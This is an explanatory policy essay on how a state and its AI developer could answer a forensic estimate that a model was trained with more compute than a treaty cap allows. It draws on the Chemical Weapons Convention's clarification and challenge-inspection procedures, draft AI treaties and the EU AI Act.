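# How an accused AI developer can answer a forensic finding of excess training compute

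## What a compute finding claims and what the accused has to explain

A forensic compute finding is an estimate, based on a finished AI model's weights or behaviour, that the model took more computing power to train than an agreement allowed or its developer declared. Such findings feature in proposals for international limits on AI training, many of which set a compute cap, the largest amount of training compute that an agreement permits. Inspectors can try to enforce a cap by monitoring the chips in data centres. In a forensic finding, an analyst instead tests the finished model and concludes that it performs too well for the compute its developer declared.

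A finding of excess training compute is a statistical inference about an event that nobody outside the developer watched. It is a poor basis for a verdict, but it can be a fair reason to ask for an explanation. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an arms control treaty in force since 1997, one state can ask another to explain a suspicious matter without first demanding an inspection. Under an AI agreement with a similar procedure, a requesting state would present the finding to the responding state, which has jurisdiction over the accused developer and would have to answer by a deadline. This exchange, called clarification, stops short of a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. An international technical body, the inspectorate, would administer the agreement.

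### Weights, tokens and FLOP

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that it uses to predict what comes next in a text. Training usually starts with random values and adjusts them repeatedly using a large body of text, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, a model's performance depends on the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the amount of compute.

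Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. At that peak rate, a thousand H100s would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days.

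For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

$$C = 6ND$$

Training compute in FLOP, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models scale, explains the factor of 6. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, which brings the total to about 6. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

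For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, because the model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI, 2026) describes Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the rule gives about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give a figure about thirty times too high.

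Even with the right N, 6ND is an approximation. It omits a term in the fuller formula in *ScAn-Bench* that grows with the length of the text sequences. More confusion comes from people counting different stages of training. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, calls its 6ND figure "an estimate, not a measured total". The figure covers pretraining (the long first stage on general text) and some later stages but leaves out reinforcement learning, and the report's figures for rival models don't all cover the same stages. A finding and a declaration could disagree simply because they count different stages.

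Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), complicates the count further. The student can gain abilities that took far more compute to develop than its own training run used, and 6ND applied to the student includes none of the teacher's compute.

### Caps exist only in proposals

As of early December 2026, no agreement capping training compute is in force. The European Union's AI Act allows developers to exceed its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but those who do take on extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the Act relies on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

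Recent diplomacy has not produced a cap either. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but agreeing to talk does not set a cap. President Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Britain wants a G20 accord in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's principles for the accord include independent verification of AI development but no compute figure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs Washington and Beijing on board.

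On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company would measure them with perplexity, a score for how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Such limits would regulate performance directly, so nobody would need to infer compute from it, which would remove much of the forensic problem.

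Proposed caps on training compute differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a level above which training is prohibited. Scher and colleagues set it at 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre both at 10^27. Three of these proposals also have a lower threshold, above which training needs a licence or monitoring: 10^22 FLOP for Scher and colleagues, and 10^25 for Miotti and colleagues and for Aguirre. The other four proposals concentrate on verification and don't specify a cap.

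Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and that setting the cap too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Their cap would rule out new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which they estimate used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. They also note that models trained at a given scale are rapidly becoming more capable as algorithms and data improve. This progress is a reason for a low cap, but it also complicates forensics, because a new model can comply with the cap and still outperform older models that used several times as much compute.

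### What the weights reveal and what an analyst has to infer

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters. In a dense model, every parameter is used on every token, so this count is N. For a mixture-of-experts model, the analyst also needs to know how many experts process each token, and can normally find that number in the configuration file that comes with the weights.

D is harder to establish, because the weights don't record how many tokens the model was trained on. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that selects, from a large collection of text, a subset good enough to train a model close to the released one. The result is a workable substitute for the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't show how much text the developer used, and the paper leaves open how much anyone can learn about training data from weights. Developers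 often publish a token count, but in a dispute the accused developer's count is the number being questioned. When the developer hasn't published a count, outsiders have to guess. For example, *Limite 1B* assumes that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, the number reported for their predecessor, Qwen3.

An analyst can skip the tokens and infer total compute from performance. This takes a set of reference models, models of known training compute. The analyst gives them and the accused model the same tests, fits a curve of performance against compute through the reference models, and finds the point on the curve where the accused model's score falls. The curve has decent support. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy follows training compute predictably. *Is there "Secret Sauce"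 in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) starts from the standard form of the relationship,

$$\log(e) = b\,\log(c) + a$$

where e is the model's error, c its training compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Researchers mostly use such curves forwards, to predict performance from compute. A forensic finding runs them backwards:

$$\log(c) = \frac{\log(e) - a}{b}$$

Estimating compute from a model's error is much more sensitive to mistakes than predicting error from compute, because the analyst has to divide by b, which is small. If b were −0.1, for example, doubling the compute would lower the error by only about 7%. So if the tests understated the model's error by 7%, perhaps because some of the questions had leaked into its training data, the compute estimate would double.

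### Why the result is a range

Apart from test noise, models trained with the same compute differ in performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models on one capability scale, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which performed similarly to xAI's Grok 4 with around a fifth of the training compute. The spread can be wider among small models. The DatologyAI team reports that its 3-billion-parameter model, trained with 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, outperformed a rival trained with 1.9 × 10^23, and credits its careful selection of training text. DatologyAI sells data curation and the comparison covers multilingual tests, so it doesn't show that such a gap is typical. Still, an analyst who had the rival as the only reference model would have overestimated the compute used for DatologyAI's model more than tenfold.

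The curve also moves over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved at one moment in training) to estimate the highest scores that developers typically reach at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to earlier generations of models and tested it on later ones. It held up well on four of six benchmarks, with a coverage error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning the boundary kept rising, so a reference curve from 2024 would overstate the compute behind a 2026 model that is good at mathematics. A boundary of this kind suits a cautious accuser better than an average curve does, because it shows roughly the least compute with which anyone has reached a given score.

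The reference models are another source of error, because their "known" compute is often itself a 6ND estimate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* used token counts collected by hand from developer pages and release papers, and found few for large proprietary models, the ones nearest to any likely cap. All these errors multiply the estimate up or down, so an honest finding gives its range as a factor ("within three times either way") rather than in plus-or-minus FLOP.

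### An invented case

The case that follows is invented, including every number in it. An agreement caps training at 10^24 FLOP. A developer releases the weights of a dense model with 30 billion parameters. The inspectorate has a declared run on file for it, that is, a training run which the developer's government reported, with 4 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP},$$

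which is under the cap. Another state then tests the model against reference models and arrives at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, with a 95% range from 10^24 to 9 × 10^24. The central estimate is about 4.2 times the declared figure, and this is the factor that the accused has to explain.

Nobody disputes the 30 billion parameters, so the finding is effectively a claim about the number of training tokens. At 3 × 10^24 FLOP, training would have used nearly 17 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion, and even the bottom of the range implies about 5.6 trillion.

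The estimate is three times the cap and 4.2 times the declaration. If the developer can account for a factor of three, the central estimate falls to the cap, which may answer the charge of overtraining, but the declaration would still be too low by a factor of 1.4. The overtraining charge also depends on which cap applies. The estimate's whole range is below 10^25 FLOP, so under any of the other three published caps the same finding would suggest at most a false declaration.

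A factor of 4.2 is also smaller than the reported gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4. We can't tell from one pair of models how often such gaps occur, but the example shows that an innocent explanation is possible.

### Answers, and the records behind them

| Answer | What the responding state asserts | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement is wrong | The tests or the reference models misled the analyst | A sound estimate would come out near 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
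| The method was more efficient | The developer got more performance out of each FLOP than the makers of the reference models did | An efficiency gain of about 4.2 |
| The capability came from another model | The model learned from a teacher or started from inherited weights | The missing compute went into the other model's training |

An efficiency gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Inherited weights are parameters taken from an earlier model rather than trained from a random start. They are common, and *TokenPrint* (2026), which presents a method for tracing a model's origins, notes that a model's published documentation may omit the checkpoint its developer started from.

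A responding state can combine answers, since the factors multiply. A measurement that is 1.5 times too high and an efficiency gain of 2.8 times together explain a 4.2-fold excess. The state also has to check whether an answer admits another violation. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which it defines to include any training run that follows a model's pretraining. Under that definition, a developer who says it started from inherited weights may be admitting that the whole declared run of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP was post-training, at about seven times the limit.

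Any answer is a claim about why the estimate came out high, and the evidence for it is the developer's training code, logs, data and checkpoints. The inspectorate would already have access to some of these records, because the same draft requires states to report every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts, with all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, to give supervised access to the data, and to hand over checkpoints on request. But records alone don't explain the high estimate. A log that shows 4 trillion tokens passing through 30 billion parameters confirms the compute of the declared run. It doesn't explain why the model performs like one trained with four times as much, and it would look the same if there had been a second, undeclared run.

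## The clarification steps of the Chemical Weapons Convention and how they have worked

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that answers an accusation by handing over its records must also explain how they settle the matter. This requirement comes from Article IX, whose 25 paragraphs govern how one member state may question another, first in writing and then, if the questioning state chooses, by inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers the treaty. Its Executive Council of 41 states handles compliance from day to day, and all the member states meet in the Conference. A Director-General heads the staff, the Technical Secretariat, which includes the inspectors.

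### Ten days to answer

Under Article IX, paragraph 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, two states "should, whenever possible" first try to clear up doubts between themselves. The duty to reply is firmer, because a state that receives a request "shall" answer as soon as possible, and within 10 days at the latest. The reply must contain enough information to answer the doubt and "an explanation of how the information provided resolves the matter".

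To request clarification, a state only has to believe that something casts doubt on compliance or that a related matter is ambiguous. It doesn't have to allege a violation. A forensic compute finding would probably qualify even with a range as wide as the one in the invented case, where the lowest estimate was exactly at the cap.

Paragraph 2 also leaves any two states free to arrange inspections or other procedures by mutual consent. A responding state that wanted to clear its name quickly could invite its accuser to look at the evidence without involving the OPCW.

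### Going through the Executive Council

The requesting state can go to the Council if a direct exchange fails or if it doesn't want to try one. Under paragraph 3, it can ask the Council for help, and the Council must share any relevant information it already has. Under paragraph 4, the Council obtains the answer on the requesting state's behalf, following a fixed sequence of steps.

| Paragraph | What happens | Time limit |
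|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | The Council forwards the request to the responding state through the Director-General | 24 hours |
| 4(b) | The responding state answers the Council | 10 days |
| 4(c) | The Council passes the answer on to the requesting state | 24 hours |
| 4(d) | A requesting state that finds the answer inadequate can have the Council ask again | None |
| 4(e) | The Council may call for a group of experts, who examine all the available information and report the facts | None |
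| 4(f) | A requesting state that is still dissatisfied can ask for a special session of the Council | None |
| 7 | The requesting state can ask for a special session of the Conference | After 60 days, or sooner if it considers the matter urgent |

The first round takes at most 12 days, but the later steps have no deadlines, so a responding state could delay a second answer and the experts could delay a report. The requesting state's protection against delay is the 60-day mark, counted from its original request to the Council.

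The experts normally come from the Technical Secretariat, though the Director-General can recruit outsiders if the staff lack the right skills. They report facts and leave the judgment to governments. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes a finding of non-compliance as a political process in which the Council plays the central part, deciding matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members. Trapp, who advised on the treaty's negotiation and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, adds that the text is vague about who determines whether a state has complied, because some negotiators wanted to leave that to each government. At the end of the clarification steps, both special sessions can recommend "any measure" they think appropriate, but a recommendation doesn't guarantee access to a laboratory.

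Paragraph 5 is less well known and could matter more to an accused AI developer. It lets a state under suspicion ask the Council to clarify that state's situation. Under a similar rule for AI, a government could ask for clarification as soon as somebody published a compute finding about one of its developers, without waiting for a formal request.

The two routes also differ in privacy. Paragraph 6 requires the Council to tell all member states about clarification requests, but paragraph 2 does not require two governments that are corresponding directly to tell the Council.

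### An inspection does not have to wait

Paragraph 8 gives every member state the right to request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory, and paragraph 10 obliges the other state to permit it. Neither paragraph requires the requesting state to seek clarification first, and paragraphs 2 and 7 expressly preserve the right to an inspection. A state could therefore request an inspection the day after asking for an explanation, or without asking for one at all.

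The requesting state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The state to be inspected gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its border. The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, only by a three-quarter majority of all its members, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither state in the dispute may vote.

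Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts, explains that blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, three-quarters of the Council's 41 members. Because the majority is of all members, a state that can't vote, or whose diplomat is still waiting for instructions from home, in effect counts as a vote for the inspection. If the Council doesn't meet within 12 hours, the inspection goes ahead.

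The inspected state has more control once the inspectors arrive. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the annex with the detailed rules, requires the state to let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The state may first remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers, and it may restrict inspectors to a random selection of buildings. If it holds anything back, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern some other way.

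The annex also requires the requesting state to designate the site, if possible with coordinates and a diagram, which is difficult when the accusation is based on forensics. A blood sample can show that someone was exposed to a nerve agent without showing where the agent was made. Similarly, a model's weights may suggest too much training compute, but they don't identify the data centre. A state that has only a forensic finding can ask for an explanation straight away, but it must get a location from another source before it can ask for an inspection.

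### From a government to a company

Article IX binds states, but a private company may be the only one that knows the answer. In the United States, 15 CFR 717.1, *Clarification procedures; challenge inspection requests pursuant to Article IX of the Convention* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2006), allows the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to write to any person or facility that the US chemical weapons rules cover. The recipient then has five working days to supply any relevant information the government needs for its answer. The Bureau undertakes to contact the recipient as early as practicable before it sends the official letter, so the company should have some warning.

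Five working days normally span a full week, so even if the Bureau sent its letter on the day the foreign request arrived, officials would have only about three of the ten days left to check the company's material and write the explanation. Officials would also be short of time under an AI agreement, because the developer holds the records, and they would have even less time under the shorter deadlines in some AI proposals.

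### Skripal, Navalny and two sets of questions

The best-documented uses of these steps concern poisonings that Western governments blame on Russia. In March 2018 somebody used a nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in the English city of Salisbury. Russia itself proposed using the consultation provisions of paragraph 2 to clear up the allegations against it, but this did not end the dispute (Meier and Kelle, 2021). In December 2025 a British inquiry found Russia responsible for the death of Dawn Sturgess, who had handled a perfume bottle containing the agent (Rampling, *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

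Russia also made the first move in the case of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, who fell ill on a flight over Russia on 20 August 2020. Doctors in Omsk treated him, and two days later he was flown to a hospital in Berlin, where German experts found traces of a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Western governments link to Russia. On 23 September Russia invoked paragraph 2 and gave Germany ten days to hand over test results, biomaterials and other clinical samples, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*.

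The accusing states took a year to use the same paragraph. On 5 October 2021, 45 of them announced four questions in *Addressing the threat from Chemical Weapons Use*: what Russia had done about the poisoning, what its investigations had concluded, what it intended to do next, and where its talks with the OPCW about an expert visit stood. Meier and Kelle point out that the group carefully framed the poisoning as a possible failure to enforce the ban at home, which is a breach of Article VII, rather than as a state's use of a chemical weapon. Russia could have reported a criminal investigation without admitting to anything worse.

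Russia replied two days later with 235 pages. Quinn (2021), in *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*, describes them as mostly official German and Russian correspondence about the case. Russia attached its own questions to Germany, France, Sweden and Britain, again under paragraph 2. It asked for the formula of the chemical the laboratories had found, and asked who had accompanied Navalny on the plane to Berlin. Several questions were about Navalny's colleague Maria Pevchikh and a water bottle with traces of the chemical on it.

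The four governments answered on 18 October. Asked about the formula, Sweden said it had acted at Germany's request and referred Russia to Germany, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia’s questions about Navalny’s poisoning* (2021). Germany pointed to the OPCW and the published version of its report, which omits the formula. In its *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021), a note of 2 November, Russia blames the omission on German insistence and calls all four replies "bereft of substance".

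Britain was just as dismissive of the Russian reply. The United Kingdom (2021) told the Conference on 29 November that the reply had made "no attempt to answer the four questions" and did not meet the standard in Article IX. Two weeks earlier, Russia's second *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021) had quoted the same standard, word for word, against Britain and the other three countries.

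On the 45 states' questions, Britain had the better case. They were about Russia's own actions, so Russia didn't need foreign laboratory data to say what it had investigated so far. Russia maintained that it couldn't establish whether there had been a crime until it received the evidence, but its doctors had treated Navalny first and could have taken samples of their own. (Russia says that the Omsk doctors found no poison.)

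Russia's complaint about the formula is harder to dismiss. There may be good reasons not to circulate the formula of a nerve agent, but Russian chemists couldn't check the central claim against their country without it. The closest thing to a shared test was a Russian proposal that OPCW and Russian experts examine the remaining samples together, with OPCW equipment, at a laboratory in St Petersburg. Russia said the Secretariat refused, while Britain blamed Russia for stalling the visit.

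An accuser with a compute finding would have less excuse for withholding its evidence than an accuser under the Convention. When a developer has released a model's weights, everyone can test the same weights, and there is no doubt about how a sample was handled on the way to the laboratory. The accused would still need to know which tests and reference models produced the estimate.

Either side could use paragraph 4 after this exchange. However, the European Union (2022) was still calling for substantive replies to the questions the 45 states had asked under paragraph 2.

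### The request of March 2026

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Russia objected that epibatidine falls outside the Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. Rampling told the Council in March that the Director-General had since confirmed that the Convention covers it.

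On 5 March 2026 the five states used the Council route under paragraph 4. Their questions, which France (2026) read out to the Council, were much blunter than those of 2021. The states asked how the toxin had got into Navalny's body in a Russian prison, what Russia had done to identify those responsible, how long Russia had been running a chemical weapons programme based on epibatidine, and why it hadn't declared the programme. Russia could respond to the last two questions only by confessing or rejecting their premise, so they were unlikely to produce new information. A request about training compute could fail in the same way if it asked why a state had hidden a second training run, when the finding showed only that a model performed better than expected.

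Both sides stated their positions before the formal answer. On 11 March, Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, told the Council on Germany's behalf that Russia's suggestion of Western involvement was "obvious nonsense". The next day, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*, the Russian representative suggested that somebody in the West might have added synthetic epibatidine to the samples, and complained that the five states hadn't explained where and how they had obtained them. It is reasonable to ask where any forensic evidence came from and how it was obtained. But the five states could hardly disprove the accusation of tampering by testing the samples again, because added toxin would show up in every later test.

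Russia responded formally on 13 March, eight days after the request. The OPCW's *Note by the Chairperson of the Executive Council* (2026) records that France submitted a further note on 4 May, the 60th day after the request and the first on which paragraph 7 allows a request for a special session of the Conference. The dispute then moved outside the treaty when the EU imposed sanctions on six Russians on 3 July over the development of epibatidine as a weapon, according to Eunews' *The EU Council imposes sanctions on six people involved in Navalny’s poisoning* (2026). Britain repeated the accusation in October, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

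Russia answered both requests, in 2021 and 2026, within the required ten days, and it accepted that the four Western replies of October 2021 had also come in time. A deadline can make a government reply, but the ten-day rule did not improve the quality of the replies.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

In almost three decades, no state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, even though states have practised them and accused others of violations. Tucker reports that at least eight countries had held trial inspections on their own territory by 2002. In February 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reviewed how OPCW members had responded to Russia's undeclared programme and its use of chemical weapons. Members had made diplomatic statements, kept Russia from co-chairing the Council and requested clarification,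 but they hadn't started a formal OPCW investigation.

This record could be read as showing that consultation has made inspections unnecessary. Trapp gives the best support for this reading. He says the OPCW used informal clarification, technical help and Council decisions with specific targets to manage a range of cases in which states fell short of their obligations. He thinks this worked well until the use of sarin and chlorine in the Syrian war, when disputes between the major powers split the Council and the Conference.

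The other reading is that states avoided inspections because they feared the confrontation. Tucker reports that in the treaty's first five years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. If consultation had resolved the concern, Washington would presumably have stopped accusing Iran. Tucker lists more plausible reasons for holding back: politics, the risk of a retaliatory inspection, and the need to protect intelligence sources, which a state may expose by explaining the basis for its concern. In the Navalny case, Meier and Kelle also doubted that inspectors would find anything, and worried that Russia might retaliate in kind or even leave the treaty.

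Each reading fits some of the cases. The successes Trapp describes largely involve states that hadn't yet carried out what they had promised, and such a state can easily correct itself. The second reading fits accusations of deliberate cheating, where the accused state has strong reasons to deny the charge and the accuser may fail to prove it.

Outsiders can't tell how many cases of each kind there have been, because the OPCW publishes almost nothing about consultations. A concern that two governments settle quietly may leave no public trace, while a failed exchange tends to appear in official documents as each side argues its case. The public record therefore probably makes clarification look less successful than it is. But not all the quiet exchanges that become public have succeeded. American officials began talks with Myanmar in February 2019 about a suspected mustard gas programme from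 the 1980s. The US government's *Strengthening the CWC and Raising the Cost of Non-Compliance* describes those talks and still urges Myanmar to declare the programme.

A state with few allies can be penalized for refusing to answer. OPCW member states suspended Syria's voting rights, and Meier and Kelle attribute the suspension to Syria's failure to comply with clarification requests. Syria regained its rights only after the Assad government fell. The OPCW can refer the gravest cases to the UN Security Council, but Russia is a permanent member and can veto action there. The United States and China, which are among the states most likely to train very large AI models, have the same veto.

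## Making the request: who asks, who answers, by when and with what evidence

The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would give a responding state half as long to answer as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The drafters borrowed their procedure from the Convention and offer it only as an illustration, since they say they aren't well versed in international law. The draft seems to be the only AI treaty proposal with a clarification procedure of this kind, apart from a near-identical version by Scher and colleagues.

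Under Article XI of the draft, any state may raise a concern about "ambiguous situations or possible non-compliance", so a forensic compute finding would qualify. The requesting state notifies the responding state and the agency's Director-General and Executive Council at the same time. The responding state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to provide clarification.

If the answer doesn't resolve the issue, the requesting state can ask the Council to help settle it. The Council can tell the inspectorate to compile more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution, all without a deadline. In a dispute over compute, closed sessions would let a developer explain its training methods to experts without publishing them. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective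 Actions, the draft's term for measures ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

### Five days or ten

Scher and colleagues chose five days because of "how quickly digital developments can propagate", and think even this may be too long. They also hope a fast procedure will persuade states to wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions.

The Convention's ten days seem about right for a finished model, with five for cases in which training may still be going on. During a training run, each day of delay brings the model closer to completion. A forensic finding is about a finished model, so the developer has already used the compute. It could use the model or build on it in the meantime, but five extra days would rarely add much danger and would make the answer much better. Even the five working days that American companies get under the chemical weapons rules would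 usually run past the government's own deadline under Article XI.

Article XI also omits the Convention's requirement to explain how the information resolves the matter, so a state could meet the deadline by sending a training log with no explanation.

### Asking before inspecting

Under *Article X* of the draft, any state can request a challenge inspection, but the request needs a majority of the 15-member Council, or eight votes. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat but no veto. Once the agency calls for an inspection, the inspected state has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

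Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Under the draft, the requesting state has to persuade eight governments, and its best argument might be a poor answer to its questions. In the version by Scher and colleagues, an inspection needs consensus on a Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either country could block an inspection of its own data centres, but not a request for clarification.

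The draft doesn't settle whether a state has to ask for an explanation before it asks for an inspection. Article XI mentions inspections as a next step if the issue remains unresolved, while Article X doesn't mention clarification. Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, argued about the same point for three years (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024, *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). Some governments wanted clarification to come first as a rule, and wanted scientific advisers to examine the answer before the treaty's Executive Council considered an inspection. Opponents feared that the delay would let traces of an explosion disappear before inspectors could look for them. Others pointed out that the two procedures could run at the same time.

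The result was Article IV.C, under which states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to clarify a concern. The responding state has 48 hours to reply. A state may request an inspection without seeking clarification first, but its request must explain why. If it did seek clarification, the request must report the results. The request also needs 30 votes on a Council of 51, which gives the state good reason to show that it tried to clarify the concern. What counts as "every effort" remains unsettled. A working group began drafting guidelines and template letters in 2002 but shelved them a year later.

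The worry about vanishing traces applies to only part of the evidence in a compute case. Released weights stay available, but the developer can delete its training records within minutes, and a request for clarification warns it that somebody is interested. A state that has only a forensic finding has no site to inspect, so it would lose very little by asking first if the request also obliged the developer to keep its records. A state that has learned the site's location from a whistleblower, and expects the developer to destroy evidence, should be able to go straight to an inspection. The test ban rule allows for both situations, and an AI agreement could copy it.

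There is also a case for asking privately before asking formally. Chalmers and Wingo cite a British account from 2003 in which British officials who doubted other states' chemical declarations wrote to the governments concerned and often met them, in confidence and without formally invoking Article IX. Some governments corrected their declarations, and others invited the British to visit a facility. This approach would suit a compute finding that turns out to rest on a bookkeeping difference, such as the two sides counting different stages of training. Article XI of the draft treaty requires the requesting state to tell the Council as soon as it raises a concern, so a private conversation would have to come before the procedure starts.

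### A government answers for its developer

Under the draft treaty, as under the Convention, the responding state answers on behalf of the company that has the records. A government can compel a company to cooperate, and it can check the company's claims and remove military secrets. If officials discover a training run above the cap while preparing the answer, Article IV requires the state to report it to the inspectorate and halt it if it is still going.

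However, a government answering for a developer may want to protect a successful company, or may not understand the company's explanation well enough to notice what is missing. Technical details can also get lost as they pass through a ministry. If the developer answered the inspectorate directly, its engineers could deal with follow-up questions the same day. But the company isn't a party to the treaty, and its government could later disown the company's answers. A sensible division would have the government sign the answer and take responsibility for it, while the developer writes the technical part and sends its engineers to the closed sessions.

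The European Union already questions developers directly. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission but can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

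This right of reply would not help much against a compute finding. The European developer reports its own compute and disputes only the conclusion drawn from it, whereas a developer accused of exceeding a cap disputes the compute figure itself, which somebody else has estimated. Showing that the model is harmless is no defense, because the cap applies regardless of risk.

The order of steps in the Act is a more useful model. Under Article 91, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, may hold a structured dialogue with a developer before it sends a formal request for information. The Commission calls its technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice". According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set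 a deadline and warn of possible fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the information is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

The Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. One set of questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another set, about copyright and training data, went to companies that had neither published summaries of their data nor taken part in informal talks, Mondaq reports. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about hacking incidents after the Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in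 Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Office seems to have used formal requests mainly where informal contact had failed or never started.

Lawyers describe the legal force of these requests differently. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under another part of the Act, a company may ignore a "simple" request, but it risks a fine if it answers misleadingly. An AI treaty should state whether failing to answer a request is a violation.

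### Letting the inspectorate ask

Under Article XI only a state can raise a concern, and the fear of retaliation that may have discouraged challenge inspections could also keep states from asking questions. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that a future AI treaty can't depend on a state being willing to accuse. They observe that formal challenge inspections tend not to happen when a great power backs the suspected violator, and they propose automatic triggers for inspections, based on compute anomalies in data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Such triggers would suit clarification requests better, because a mistaken request takes up some of the accused's staff time but doesn't expose a data centre to foreign officials, as a mistaken inspection does.

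Under Article X of the draft, the Council may ask a state for more information because of the inspectorate's own analysis, without waiting for another state to complain. But the Council, which is made up of governments, still has to decide to ask.

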